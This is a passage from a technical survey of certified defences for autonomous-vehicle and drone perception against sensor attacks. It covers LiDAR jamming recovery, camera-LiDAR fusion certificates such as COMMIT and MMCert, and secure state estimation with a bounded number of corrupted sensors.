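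In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) recover the real points from data that sensors normally discard. A LiDAR records the light it receives over time but keeps only the highest peak. Under jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the weaker real echo is often still in the recording. Many modern sensors fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses, while the real echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. Yoshida and colleagues trained a network to find and remove the shared pulses.

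In tests with a real sensor and real jamming, the method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor stood still and 73% when it was moving. Without it, three standard detectors found almost nothing. This is the first successful defence against jamming, but its remaining errors have no proven bound. In simulation with five simultaneous lasers, it restored 86% of the points in a 90° sector to within 0.5 m of their true distance. A full sector has 14,400 measurements at the resolution tested, so about 2,000 could be off by more than 0.5 m. That is ten times PointCert's limit, although the errors are spread over the whole sector rather than concentrated on one object.

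### From one object to a moving car

PointGuard, PointCert and the 2025 method classify a cloud that contains a single object, sometimes with a little background, but a self-driving car first has to find the objects in a scan of the whole street. If an attacker creates a fake car on an empty road, there is no original object whose label a certificate could preserve. If the attacker hides a pedestrian, the classifier never runs on the pedestrian's points.

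Zhang and colleagues mention a certificate by Fischer and colleagues for segmentation, which labels every point in a cloud. Because the certificate is based on randomized smoothing, it does not cover added or removed points. None of the point-count certificates discussed here covers detection in a full scene.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated how such errors affect a car's emergency braking and cruise control. They put the errors directly into the detector's output, so their results concern how long an error lasts, not how many altered points cause it. When the car ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 s on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average. A phantom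 obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases it lasted less than 0.3 s.

Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before braking prevented 63.7% of the false emergency stops. At ten frames a second, this rule also delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 s, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m. An attacker can defeat the rule by keeping the phantom visible for longer.

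A certificate for each scan would therefore be most useful if it limited how many scans in a row can be wrong. At ten scans a second, the collisions began after about four wrong scans in a row. A sustained attack can produce long runs of errors, but according to the survey *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, these lead to a collision only if the hidden object is also close and moving, and the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors when the car combines their data.

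False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) did this in *D-SLAMSpoof*, even in places with many landmarks, such as city streets. They detected the attack by comparing the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's movement with the motion sensors' estimate. This defence has also been tested but has no certificate.

Existing proofs about control from LiDAR data do not count altered points. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified a model racing car whose neural network steers directly from LiDAR distances. The verification tools of the time could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan for such a car has 1,081. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) allows for an attacker. Its drone calculates what its LiDAR should measure from its estimated position, discards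 the sectors of the scan that disagree, and uses a barrier function to choose safe movements. In an urban delivery test, the drone stayed safe where a standard controller failed.

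## Camera and LiDAR combined: detecting a turned or displaced car

When the car ahead turns by a few degrees, almost every LiDAR point on it moves, so a certificate that covers only a limited number of altered points does not apply. The camera image of the car changes too. Most self-driving cars combine the two sensors, which is called fusion, so that each can make up for the other's errors. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify that a fusion system still detects the car ahead and roughly locates it at every angle or distance within a stated range. They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator.

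### One number changes both inputs

The attacker, who could be anyone driving the car ahead, chooses a single number z, which is either that car's angle, up to 30° to each side, or its distance, between 10 and 15 m. This number determines both the camera image and the point cloud, so the perturbation set contains one pair of inputs for each value of z. The set does not include stickers or forged echoes.

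Huang and colleagues chose 30° because a car changing lanes usually turns less than that. They chose the distances because every detector they tried was accurate below 10 m and much worse at 15 m.

They need only a way to produce the camera and LiDAR inputs for any z they choose, not a formula for how the inputs depend on z. A simulator can do this, but on a real road someone would have to record the same scene at hundreds of angles.

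A detector returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues certify two properties for every z in the range:

- **Detection:** the confidence for the car ahead is at least 0.8.
- **Overlap:** the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

### The median of noisy detections

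Policy smoothing bounds the probability of an event, such as winning a game. A detector returns numbers, such as the position of a box's left edge, and averaging these under noise gives weak guarantees. Suppose the edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pixels and its average position is 500. If an attack changes the input by as much as the standard deviation of the noise, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 159 and 841. The bound is this loose because it uses only the average and the range, so it has to hold even for a detector whose output jumps between 0 and 1,000.

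*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median of the noisy answers instead. Without an attack, 16% of the answers fall below the 16th percentile. Falling below that position is a yes-or-no event, so the basic smoothing bound applies, and an attack of the same size can raise its probability from 16% to at most 50%. The median under attack therefore cannot drop below the original 16th percentile, and by the same argument it cannot rise above the original 84th. If the answers without an attack are normally distributed around 500 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the median stays between 495 and 505.

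### Separate noise and a grid

Pixel values and point coordinates have different units, so noise that suits one sensor may be far too strong or too weak for the other. Huang and colleagues therefore allow separate standard deviations, σx for the image and σp for the point cloud. Dividing each sensor's data by its own standard deviation turns the two inputs into one long list of numbers with equal noise on each. If the image changes by Mx and the point cloud by Mp, both in the ℓ2 norm, the size of the combined change is

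shift = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²).

For example, if Mx/σx = 0.6 and Mp/σp = 0.8, the shift is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The guaranteed median is the 16th percentile, since Φ(0 − 1) ≈ 0.16. To certify a confidence of 0.8, at least 84% of the noisy copies must reach that confidence. Doubling σp would reduce the shift to 0.72 and the required share to 76%, but the detector would have to handle a noisier point cloud. The published experiments use equal σx and σp, so they do not show how much choosing the two separately helps.

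A single certificate for the whole range would have to cover a very large shift. If 200 LiDAR points lie on the car and all move with it, a displacement of 5 m gives Mp = 71 m, which is 141 times the σp of 0.5 used for displacement. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range into steps of 0.1° for rotation or 1 cm for displacement. With a 1 cm step, the same 200 points give Mp = 0.14 m and a LiDAR shift of 0.28.

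At each grid point, Huang and colleagues run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the inputs and find the percentile that the shift requires. The smallest result over the grid is the certified value. To reach 95% confidence for a scene with 600 grid points, they must allow for sampling error at each one. With a shift of 1, they would use roughly the 115th lowest of the 1,000 outputs instead of the 159th. Certifying one scene for rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector, or more than eight hours at 20 runs a second. They intend this as a check before deployment. A car on the road could not repeat it, because it has no images of the car ahead at other angles.

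### Between the grid points

The certificate also needs a limit on how much the inputs can change between two neighbouring grid angles. Huang and colleagues use the difference between the inputs at those two angles. This limit is valid only if no two angles in between give inputs that differ by more. They call this condition the partition assumption and acknowledge that it is hard to prove.

A glint off the windscreen that appears at 10.05° but not at 10.0° or 10.1° would violate the assumption. A laser beam that hits the wing mirror only at 10.05° and otherwise continues to a wall behind the car would also violate it, because the measured point would jump by several metres.

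To check this assumption experimentally, Huang and colleagues compared random pairs of images from six locations. The images at the ends of each interval always differed more than the random pairs did. The check did not include point clouds. Its rotation intervals were 0.06° wide, so it did not test the assumption over the 0.1° steps that the certificates use.

Because only the angle varies, Huang and colleagues could also cover most of the range with plain testing, by trying 6,000 angles per scene, 0.01° apart, and recording the worst result. For the angles in between, the certificate adds a guarantee only if the partition assumption holds.

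### Why overlap is harder to certify

Confidence is a single number, and only a decrease does harm. A box has seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. An error in either direction in any of these can reduce the overlap, and the errors combine.

Take a car 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high. Suppose the certificate places the centre of the predicted box within 30 cm lengthwise, 20 cm sideways and 10 cm vertically, and each of its dimensions within 10%, with the heading exactly right. The worst box within these limits has an overlap of 0.61 with the true one. The formula that Huang and colleagues prove gives only 0.33, so the scene would fail at a threshold of 0.5.

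The formula is loose for two reasons. It uses the smallest possible box to calculate the shared volume and the largest possible box to calculate the total, although no single box is both. It also subtracts the parts that could stick out on every side of the car, although a displaced box sticks out further on one side and less on the other.

### Certified rates in the simulator

Huang and colleagues compared two fusion models, CLOCs and FocalsConv, with a camera-only model, MonoCon, and a LiDAR-only model, SECOND. CLOCs merges the object proposals of a camera network with those of SECOND. FocalsConv feeds image features into a LiDAR network. The tests used 62 scenes from 15 places in one simulated town, with cars of three colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. The tables give the share of scenes with a certificate for the whole range.

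| Rotation up to | Detection: 10° | 20° | 30° | Overlap: 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 89% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 69% | 53% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

| Distance from 10 m up to | Detection: 11 m | 13 m | 15 m | Overlap: 11 m | 13 m | 15 m |
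|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 65% | 52% | 27% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 68% | 65% | 61% | 79% | 48% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither fusion model is best throughout. FocalsConv always detects a turned car, but its overlap is never certified. CLOCs is the only model with any certified overlap at 30° or beyond 12 m, but from 15° on its certified detection rate is lower than that of the camera alone. Huang and colleagues add a third fusion model, MVX-Net, in the version of the paper published in 2025. It has high certified detection rates, 85% even for displacement up to 15 m, but no certified overlap. The certified rate of 99.71% listed for it at 30° must be an error, because it is higher than the 93.55% measured under attack and no whole number of the 62 scenes gives 99.71%.

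Some of the zeros come from the thresholds or the looseness of the proof. SECOND's detection rate is zero because its confidence falls below 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the certified rate under rotation is 100% up to 25° and 63% at 30°. For FocalsConv at 10°, the overlap stayed above 0.5 in every scene under the attacks tried, but no scene could be certified.

SECOND's 100% for overlap is also doubtful, because an appendix table lists 0% for the same model and grid on 15 of the 62 scenes. If that table is right, the rate over all scenes is at most 76%.

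Smoothing also has a drawback. Without it, CLOCs detected the car at every tested angle up to 20° in all scenes, but at every tested angle up to 30° in only 3% of scenes. With smoothing, the certified detection rate is 50% for both ranges.

All the models scored 100% on ordinary simulated driving scenes. On KITTI, a benchmark recorded on real roads, the camera-only model MonoCon has an average precision of 19%, compared with 78 to 85% for SECOND and the two fusion models. The simulator therefore probably makes MonoCon look better than it would on a road.

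### Three figures for one improvement

The abstract puts the advantage of fusion over single-sensor models at "at most 48.39%", while the introduction gives 25.19% for detection and 53.23% for overlap. All of these are differences in percentage points, and they come from different rows of the tables:

- **48.39** is the certified overlap of CLOCs for displacement up to 13, 14 or 15 m, where both single-sensor models have zero.
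- **53.23** is the certified overlap of CLOCs for rotation up to 30°, where both single-sensor models again have zero.
- **25.19** should be 24.19, the difference between FocalsConv's 100% and MonoCon's 75.81% for detection under rotation.

None of these gains is the maximum. For rotation up to 25°, CLOCs has a certified overlap rate of 67.74%, while both single-sensor models have zero. Even for displacement alone, the gap reaches 50 points at 12 m. The introduction's detection and overlap figures also come from different fusion models, so no single system achieves both gains. However, the camera-only model beats CLOCs on detection by 26 points at 20° and beyond.

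### When a second sensor helps

The formula for the shift shows a disadvantage of fusion. In the example with ratios of 0.6 and 0.8, a LiDAR-only detector would have a shift of 0.8 and could use the 21st percentile. Adding the camera increases the shift to 1 and lowers the percentile to the 16th. If one movement changes both inputs, a second sensor helps only when it steadies the detector's answers enough to outweigh this loss.

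Combining camera and LiDAR can help detect a turned or displaced car when the two sensors have different weaknesses. In one scene, the camera-only model MonoCon failed to detect the car when it was turned more than 20°, possibly because a puddle and some distant trees had a similar colour. CLOCs, which uses both sensors, detected it at every angle. The LiDAR-only model SECOND failed in scenes where benches or grass were close to the car, and the camera could compensate for this.

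Deceiving each sensor separately is harder than deceiving only one. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that a sticker hardly affects LiDAR, and that combining stickers with laser pulses would cost more and require precise timing. As long as one sensor is unaffected, some fusion rule could in principle rely on it.

Cao and colleagues attack both sensors at once by changing an object's shape, which alters both the image and the point cloud. They start from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjust its surface until the fusion system no longer detects it. The altered cone looks slightly worn. With full knowledge of the target system, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.AI. Objects made for one fusion algorithm also worked on others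 about 75% of the time. The researchers printed the objects, and one went undetected in 107 of 108 frames from a real LiDAR on a car. In a small-scale test with both sensors, the object went undetected at 85 to 90% of 20 random positions. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

Some attacks on a single sensor also defeat fusion. Cheng, Choi and colleagues, in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attack fusion models through the camera alone, which is cheaper to attack than LiDAR. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes the frustum attack, which places false LiDAR points in line with a real object. It reports that a few tens of these points compromised three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models. The attacker needs no knowledge of the software. The camera helps little against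 this attack because it does see an object in that direction, and it measures direction much better than distance.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites evidence that training a fusion model against attacks on one input can make it less robust to attacks on another.

COMMIT's certificate covers none of these attacks, because it applies to turned or displaced cars, not to a reshaped cone or a car with false points in front of it. Guarantees that assume a limit on the number of corrupted sensors do not cover the cone either, because it corrupts both the camera and the LiDAR.

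### Limiting the changes to each sensor

A different certificate for fused inputs, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), allows arbitrary changes to a limited number of values from each sensor. It applies PointGuard's random sampling to two inputs at once. For road segmentation, which labels each pixel as road or not, the inputs are a colour image and a LiDAR depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The method keeps 9,000 random pixels of the colour image and 1,000 of the depth image, labels the road from these alone, repeats this 100 times and takes a vote on each pixel's label.

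The proof uses the probability that a random selection contains no altered pixel. Since the camera and LiDAR selections are independent, this is the product of the probabilities for each sensor. If the attacker alters 10 pixels in each image, it is 0.82 × 0.98, or about 0.81. As in PointGuard, the winning label's lead must exceed twice the probability that the selection contains an altered pixel, so here it must exceed 39 percentage points.

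Sampling the two sensors separately, as MMCert does, helps when one sensor is easier to attack. The earlier method, randomized ablation, puts all pixels into one pool and keeps 10,000 of them. If the attacker alters four times as many depth pixels as colour pixels, randomized ablation guarantees the result of even a unanimous vote against at most about 13 altered colour pixels and 51 altered depth pixels. MMCert raises these limits to about 25 and 99. If the attacker alters equally many pixels in both images, the limit is about 32 in each for both methods. These figures ignore the error from taking only 100 samples, which lowers the limits further.

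Wang and colleagues found that MMCert gave better certified results than the single pool in all their comparisons. In a test of recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert certified more than 40% of the samples when the attacker could alter eight video frames and eight audio frames, while randomized ablation certified none.

A turned car changes far more pixels than MMCert can tolerate, and COMMIT's perturbation set doesn't include arbitrary changes to a few pixels. An attacker might also combine small changes to every pixel with a few arbitrary changes elsewhere. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to such a mixture, but for safety filters that judge an image and a text together, not for camera and LiDAR.

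The reshaped cone exceeds MMCert's limit too. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a cone 70 cm high and 40 cm wide that is 20 m away covers an area about 25 pixels high and 14 wide. That is several times the 32 pixels per image that MMCert can tolerate when the vote is unanimous, and the cone grows in both images as the car approaches.

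## A drone with compromised sensors: how many can be corrupted

The reshaped traffic cone defeated sensor fusion because it deceived both the camera and the LiDAR. Another family of guarantees holds even if an attacker completely controls some of the sensors, provided their number stays within a limit. The attacker may know the system, its true state and the defence, and can make each corrupted sensor report any value at any moment. Researchers first developed this theory for power grids, chemical plants and similar control systems. In 2025 a group tested it in flight on a drone that had to stay inside a square area while one of its position readings was false.

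### Outvoting a false sensor

Suppose a car has two speed sensors, one reading 10 km/h and the other 50 km/h, and an attacker may control either one. The true speed could be 10, with the second sensor false, or 50, with the first one false. No algorithm can tell which from the readings, because they are the same in both cases. Averaging them gives 30, which is wrong in both cases.

With a third sensor, the drone can determine its speed even if one reading is false. If the readings are 10, 10 and 50 and at most one is false, the true speed is 10, since a speed of 50 would require two false readings. The drone needs five sensors to tolerate two false readings, and 2q + 1 to tolerate q.

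Few machines carry three copies of every sensor, but their sensors often measure related quantities. A position sensor also reveals speed through changes in position over time, although a speed sensor does not reveal position. When counting votes, we therefore have to consider which states each sensor can distinguish.

### The 2q condition

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the exact condition for systems with linear dynamics:

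x(t + 1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes in one time step, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds to each sensor's reading, which is always zero for an intact sensor. The formula leaves out control commands because the defender knows them and can subtract their effect. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, but the defender does not know which ones.

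Take two different states and let z be the difference between them. The difference shows up in a sensor if, at some time step, the intact sensor would give different readings for the two states. The theorem is then:

The state can be recovered despite any q corrupted sensors exactly when every nonzero z shows up in more than 2q sensors.

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose some difference z shows up in at most 2q sensors. Divide these sensors into two groups, G and H, with at most q in each. In one scenario, the true state is x, and the attacker makes the sensors in G read as they would for x + z. In another, the true state is x + z, and the attacker makes the sensors in H read as they would for x. In both scenarios, G reads as if the state were x + z, H reads as if it were x, and the other sensors read the same for both states. The two scenarios produce identical readings at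 every time step, so no algorithm can recover the state.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose two different states both explain the readings, each with at most q corrupted sensors. A sensor that is intact in both explanations must read the same for both states. The two states can therefore give different readings only at sensors that are corrupted in at least one explanation, and there are at most 2q of these. So if every pair of different states gives different readings at more than 2q sensors, only one state can explain the readings.

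The two speed sensors fail the condition because 2 is not more than 2. If the car instead has one speed sensor and two position sensors and drives at a constant speed, it can recover its speed despite one corrupted sensor, because two states with different speeds lead to different positions and so produce different readings on all three sensors. The car still cannot be sure of its position then, because two states with the same speed but different positions differ only in the readings of the two position sensors.

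No system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems, meaning all but a negligible set of matrices A and C, can correct attacks on any number below half. Real machines tend to fall in that negligible set because engineers build most sensors to measure one quantity each. The drone has eight readings, so a typical system of its size could correct attacks on three. But a difference in the drone's position along one axis changes only two of those readings, so the drone cannot correct an attack on even one.

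Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it, because every difference only has to show up in more than q sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points out that codes for sending data have the same two thresholds. A receiver who gets each bit twice can detect one flipped copy, and a receiver who gets it three times can correct it.

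### Search, noise and moving attacks

The obvious way to find the state is to try every possible set of corrupted sensors. With 8 sensors and 1 corrupted there are 8 sets, with 20 sensors and 5 corrupted there are 15,504, and with 30 sensors and 10 corrupted there are about 30 million. The problem is NP-hard in general.

Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements between the state and the readings, instead of the number of sensors that disagree. When several sensors measure one quantity in the same units, the method returns the median, which is 10 for readings of 10, 10 and 50. It can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose a car is standing still, and one of its three speed sensors reports in centimetres per second while the other two report in metres per second. An attacker makes the first sensor read 100. The true speed of 0 gives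 a total disagreement of 100, while a speed of 1 m/s gives a total of only 2, so the method returns 1 m/s. Converting the units fixes this case, but in some systems the difference between the readings for two states is concentrated in a few sensors whatever the units.

Noise makes even intact sensors disagree slightly, so a disagreement no longer proves an attack. Mishra and colleagues search for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, are consistent with the estimate computed from them. They prove that the average error is then no worse than the error from using only the least informative group of intact sensors the attacker could leave. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could set all corrupted readings to zero.

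Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, show that the estimation error can be kept bounded exactly when the 2q condition holds for differences that do not die out on their own. For example, drag brings two boats that start at different speeds to the same speed, so that difference matters less than a difference in position, which persists.

The theory also depends on the attacker staying with the same sensors. In *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019) warn that if the set changes over time, the estimates in this literature can be wrong by any amount. Fawzi and colleagues consider a fixed set realistic because taking over a sensor takes time. That is plausible for hacked sensors but not for a sticker, which can leave one camera's view and enter another's as the vehicle moves. A method that uses only the last few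 readings is less exposed, because only sensors falsified within that short window count toward the limit.

### When no controller can be safe

Suppose two states can produce the same readings and no action is safe in both. A controller that receives only these readings has to treat both states alike, so it is unsafe in at least one of them. Even if it chooses at random, it picks an unsafe action at least half the time in one of the states, because every action is unsafe in at least one of them. This argument assumes nothing else about the controller, so it applies to a simple rule and to a neural network of any size, however well trained.

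When the taxiing aircraft's possible positions reach both edges of the runway, no single action is safe in all of them, because the aircraft cannot stop. A drone that may be near either edge of its area can hover, which is safe in both cases. Likewise, a car whose speed sensors read 10 and 50 km/h can keep the following distance that 50 km/h requires. A system that fails the 2q condition can therefore still be safe if the states that fit the readings share a safe action.

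### Keeping every plausible state

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) build a controller for this situation in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. If at most s of p sensors are corrupted, at least p − s are intact. The plausible states are therefore those that agree with all the readings from some set of p − s sensors, and the method finds them by checking every such set. If every difference between two states shows up in more than s sensors, there are finitely many plausible states, and if every difference shows up in more than 2s, there is only one. If some difference shows up in s or fewer sensors, there may be infinitely many.

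The simulated vehicle has four state variables, its position and velocity along two axes, and two sensors for each variable. The attacker controls one sensor for the x position, one for the x velocity and one for the y position. All three report a made-up trajectory that obeys the vehicle's equations of motion. This leaves the controller with four plausible states, because the x position and x velocity must be both true or both false to fit the vehicle's motion, while the y position can be true or false independently. Among the commands that are safe in all four states, the controller picks the one closest to the desired command, and the vehicle stays inside its square.

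In this simulation, three pairs of sensors disagree and at most three sensors are false, so each pair contains exactly one false sensor. The attacker could have done more damage by falsifying both x-position sensors in the same way. Every x position would then have been plausible, and no command could have been safe for all of them.

If only one sensor is corrupted, all plausible states agree on both velocities, because a false velocity would also contradict the position sensors. Tan and colleagues prove that the vehicle can then respect a speed limit under any such attack, even when it does not know its position.

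Finding all plausible states takes exponential time in general. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) skip this step and compute a bound on the safety condition directly from the sensor readings. This is much faster, but it makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

### The filter on the drone

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a real drone, which has noisy sensors and nonlinear dynamics. The drone's ordinary autopilot handles the nonlinearity, and the filter only issues velocity commands. A linear model describes how quickly the drone reaches the commanded velocity. Along each of two axes, the drone has two position readings and two velocity readings, and the attacker may control one of these eight readings.

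Every 0.05 s, the filter goes through the eight possible sets of seven readings. For each set, it finds the state that best fits the recent readings. If the error of that fit exceeds the assumed limit on sensor noise, at least one of the seven readings must be false, and the filter discards the set. Otherwise, it keeps the state and adds a margin around it for the noise. If the noise limit is 2 cm, two states that both fit a position reading can differ by at most 4 cm in that position.

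The filter then looks for the velocity command closest to the desired one that satisfies a barrier condition for every state that remains plausible. The condition limits how much of its distance to the boundary the drone may lose in one step. If the limit is 5% and the plausible positions are 1 m and 0.2 m from the boundary, the nearer position limits the drone to moving 1 cm closer, which corresponds to 0.2 m/s. Rober and colleagues' filter for the taxiing aircraft also checks one command against many states, but a limit on pixel changes keeps those states close together, whereas here they can be metres apart.

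Tan and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe if there is always a command that satisfies every condition. They cannot verify this in advance, and under some attacks no such command exists. The drone then switches to a zero-velocity command, which is sensible if it has room to stop, but the theorem does not cover this fallback.

### Simulated and real flights

The drone's task was to fly repeatedly to the four corners of a square. In simulation, the square lay 0.3 m inside a boundary 6 m from the centre. In the real flights, it lay 0.2 m inside a boundary 3 m from the centre. The attacker falsified one of the two readings of the x position. The table shows the results with an ordinary safety filter, which trusts the readings.

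| False reading | Simulation | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 m: crossed the boundary | 2.5 m: crossed |
| Random noise added | 0.5 m standard deviation: stayed inside | 0.75 m: stayed inside |
| True value multiplied | by 0.2: crossed | by 0.25: crossed |
| True value shifted | by 0.5 m: stayed inside | by 1.5 m: crossed |

When Tan and colleagues switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the safe area and stayed there in every case. It resumed its normal route after the constant and multiplied readings, but after the 1.5 m shift it avoided the right-hand side.

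The filter's rules explain this difference. A constant reading contradicts the velocity sensors as soon as the drone moves, so the filter can discard it. A shifted reading changes at the right speed, so the filter can never identify which position reading is false. It must keep both positions inside the boundary, which limits the true position to 1.5 m on the right but still lets it reach 3 m on the left.

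A larger shift would make the drone hover until the attack ends. If the two readings differ by more than the 6 m width of the real flight area, they cannot both be inside it, and no velocity command satisfies the barrier conditions for both. The attacker cannot push the drone across the boundary but can keep it from completing its task, just as attackers can force uncertified steps in the robot arm and false alerts in image classification.

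The flights tested less than the theorem covers. The drone carries two flight controllers, each with its own sensors, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the two sets never differed by real sensor noise, which the new theory was meant to handle. The attacks simply modified one reading in software. The primary flight controller, which carried out the velocity commands, still used its own unaltered estimates. If an attacker also falsified those, the drone might not follow its commands, and the linear model behind the proof would be wrong.

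The guarantee also depends on what counts as a sensor. Each flight controller combines its satellite receiver, motion sensors and other instruments into a single estimate, which supplies four of the filter's eight readings. A false satellite signal could alter all four, but the proof for this drone covers only one corrupted reading. The designers could instead treat each flight controller as a single sensor. If one of the two were corrupted, two plausible states would remain, and the same kind of filter could use them.

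### Interval fusion

When several sensors measure the same quantity, a simpler method works without a model of motion. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and an intact sensor's interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are corrupted, the true value lies in at least n − f intervals. Marzullo's algorithm returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f intervals.

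Suppose three sensors measure a drone's speed, which is 10.5 m/s. Two intact sensors report 9–11 and 10–13 m/s, and the third reports a false interval. With f = 1, the algorithm finds the values that lie in at least two intervals. The table also shows the result when a fourth sensor reports 9.5–11.5 m/s, in which case a value must lie in at least three intervals.

| False interval | Result with three sensors | Result with four sensors |
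|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 10–11 | 10–11 |
| 11.2–13.2 | 10–13 | 10–11.5 |
| 0–100 | 9–13 | 9.5–11.5 |

Every result contains the true speed, but the false sensor can make the result less precise. With three sensors, the last result is wider than either intact interval, while with four it is no wider than the narrowest intact one. Marzullo proves the general rule. If fewer than a third of the sensors are false, the result is never wider than some intact sensor's interval. If at least a third but fewer than half are false, it is never wider than some sensor's interval, though that sensor may be false. If half or more are false, the attacker can make the result as wide as desired.

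A controller can act on the worst value in the interval. In Marzullo's example, a pressure vessel's relief valve opens if any value in the interval exceeds the limit. This prevents an explosion, though the valve may open unnecessarily.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a proof assistant to confirm that the result always contains the true value. He prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, though, because a small change in one sensor's interval can change Marzullo's result sharply. In the example with three sensors, a false interval of 12.9–14.9 gives 10–13, but moving it up by 0.2 m/s gives 10–11. Schmid and Schossmaier take the (f + 1)-th largest lower end and the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end, which gives 10–13 in both cases. Their result also always contains the true value. At least one of the f + 1 largest lower ends belongs to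 an intact sensor and is therefore no higher than the true value, so the smallest of them is not higher either. The same reasoning works for the upper ends.

An attacker needs to know the other sensors' intervals to widen the result as much as possible. In many vehicles, the sensors share a data line on which each one can read what the others have sent. *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2016) therefore recommends that the most precise sensors send first, before an attacker who controls them can learn the other readings. The paper finds that an attacker gains most from controlling precise sensors and that controlling the least precise ones doesn't increase the worst-case width, so designers should protect the precise ones first. It also uses the vehicle's known dynamics to carry earlier intervals forward in time, which never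 widens the result and can make it much narrower. Ivanov and colleagues tested both ideas on a ground robot.

If several computers each combine the readings, a corrupted sensor can send them different values. According to *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022), this creates an unavoidable tradeoff between how accurate the computers' results are and how well they agree.

### What learned perception would need

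A neural network that estimates position from an image can serve as a sensor in these theorems if its error has a known limit when it is not under attack. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a limit carries over to the whole system. If any p − 2s intact sensors locate the state within a ball of radius δ, then every plausible state lies within 4δ of the true one.

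The proof starts with any group of p − s sensors whose readings are consistent. At most s of them are corrupted, so the group contains at least p − 2s intact sensors. The ball computed from these intact sensors contains the true state and overlaps the ball computed from the whole group. Each ball is 2δ across, so no state in the whole group's ball is more than 4δ from the true one. If δ is 0.5 m, an attacker who controls s sensors can mislead the system by at most 2 m.

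The simulated vehicle had five sensors, which measured its two coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Two of the sensors were corrupted. Any three sensors are enough to work out the vehicle's state, as long as it is moving and does not always move parallel to one of the axes. The vehicle stayed inside a 6 m wide strip with the filter but left it without the filter. Stopping would be a poor fallback, since the vehicle would lose the information it needs to identify the corrupted sensors.

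The limit δ has to hold for every intact network on every image. A network that makes a large error in fog counts as one of the s corrupted networks, even though nobody attacked it. The taxiing aircraft's estimator exceeded its assumed error on about one test image in 300, and with several such networks, at least one would exceed it on a larger share of images. The error limits that Dean, Matni and colleagues derive from nearby training positions are closer to what the theorem requires, though they also depend on assumptions about unseen images.

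Sensors must also fail independently, as Marzullo explicitly requires, but identical sensors often do not. Elmenreich (2008) gives the example of infrared distance sensors, which all make the same error when ambient light disturbs them, and recommends combining different types of sensor.

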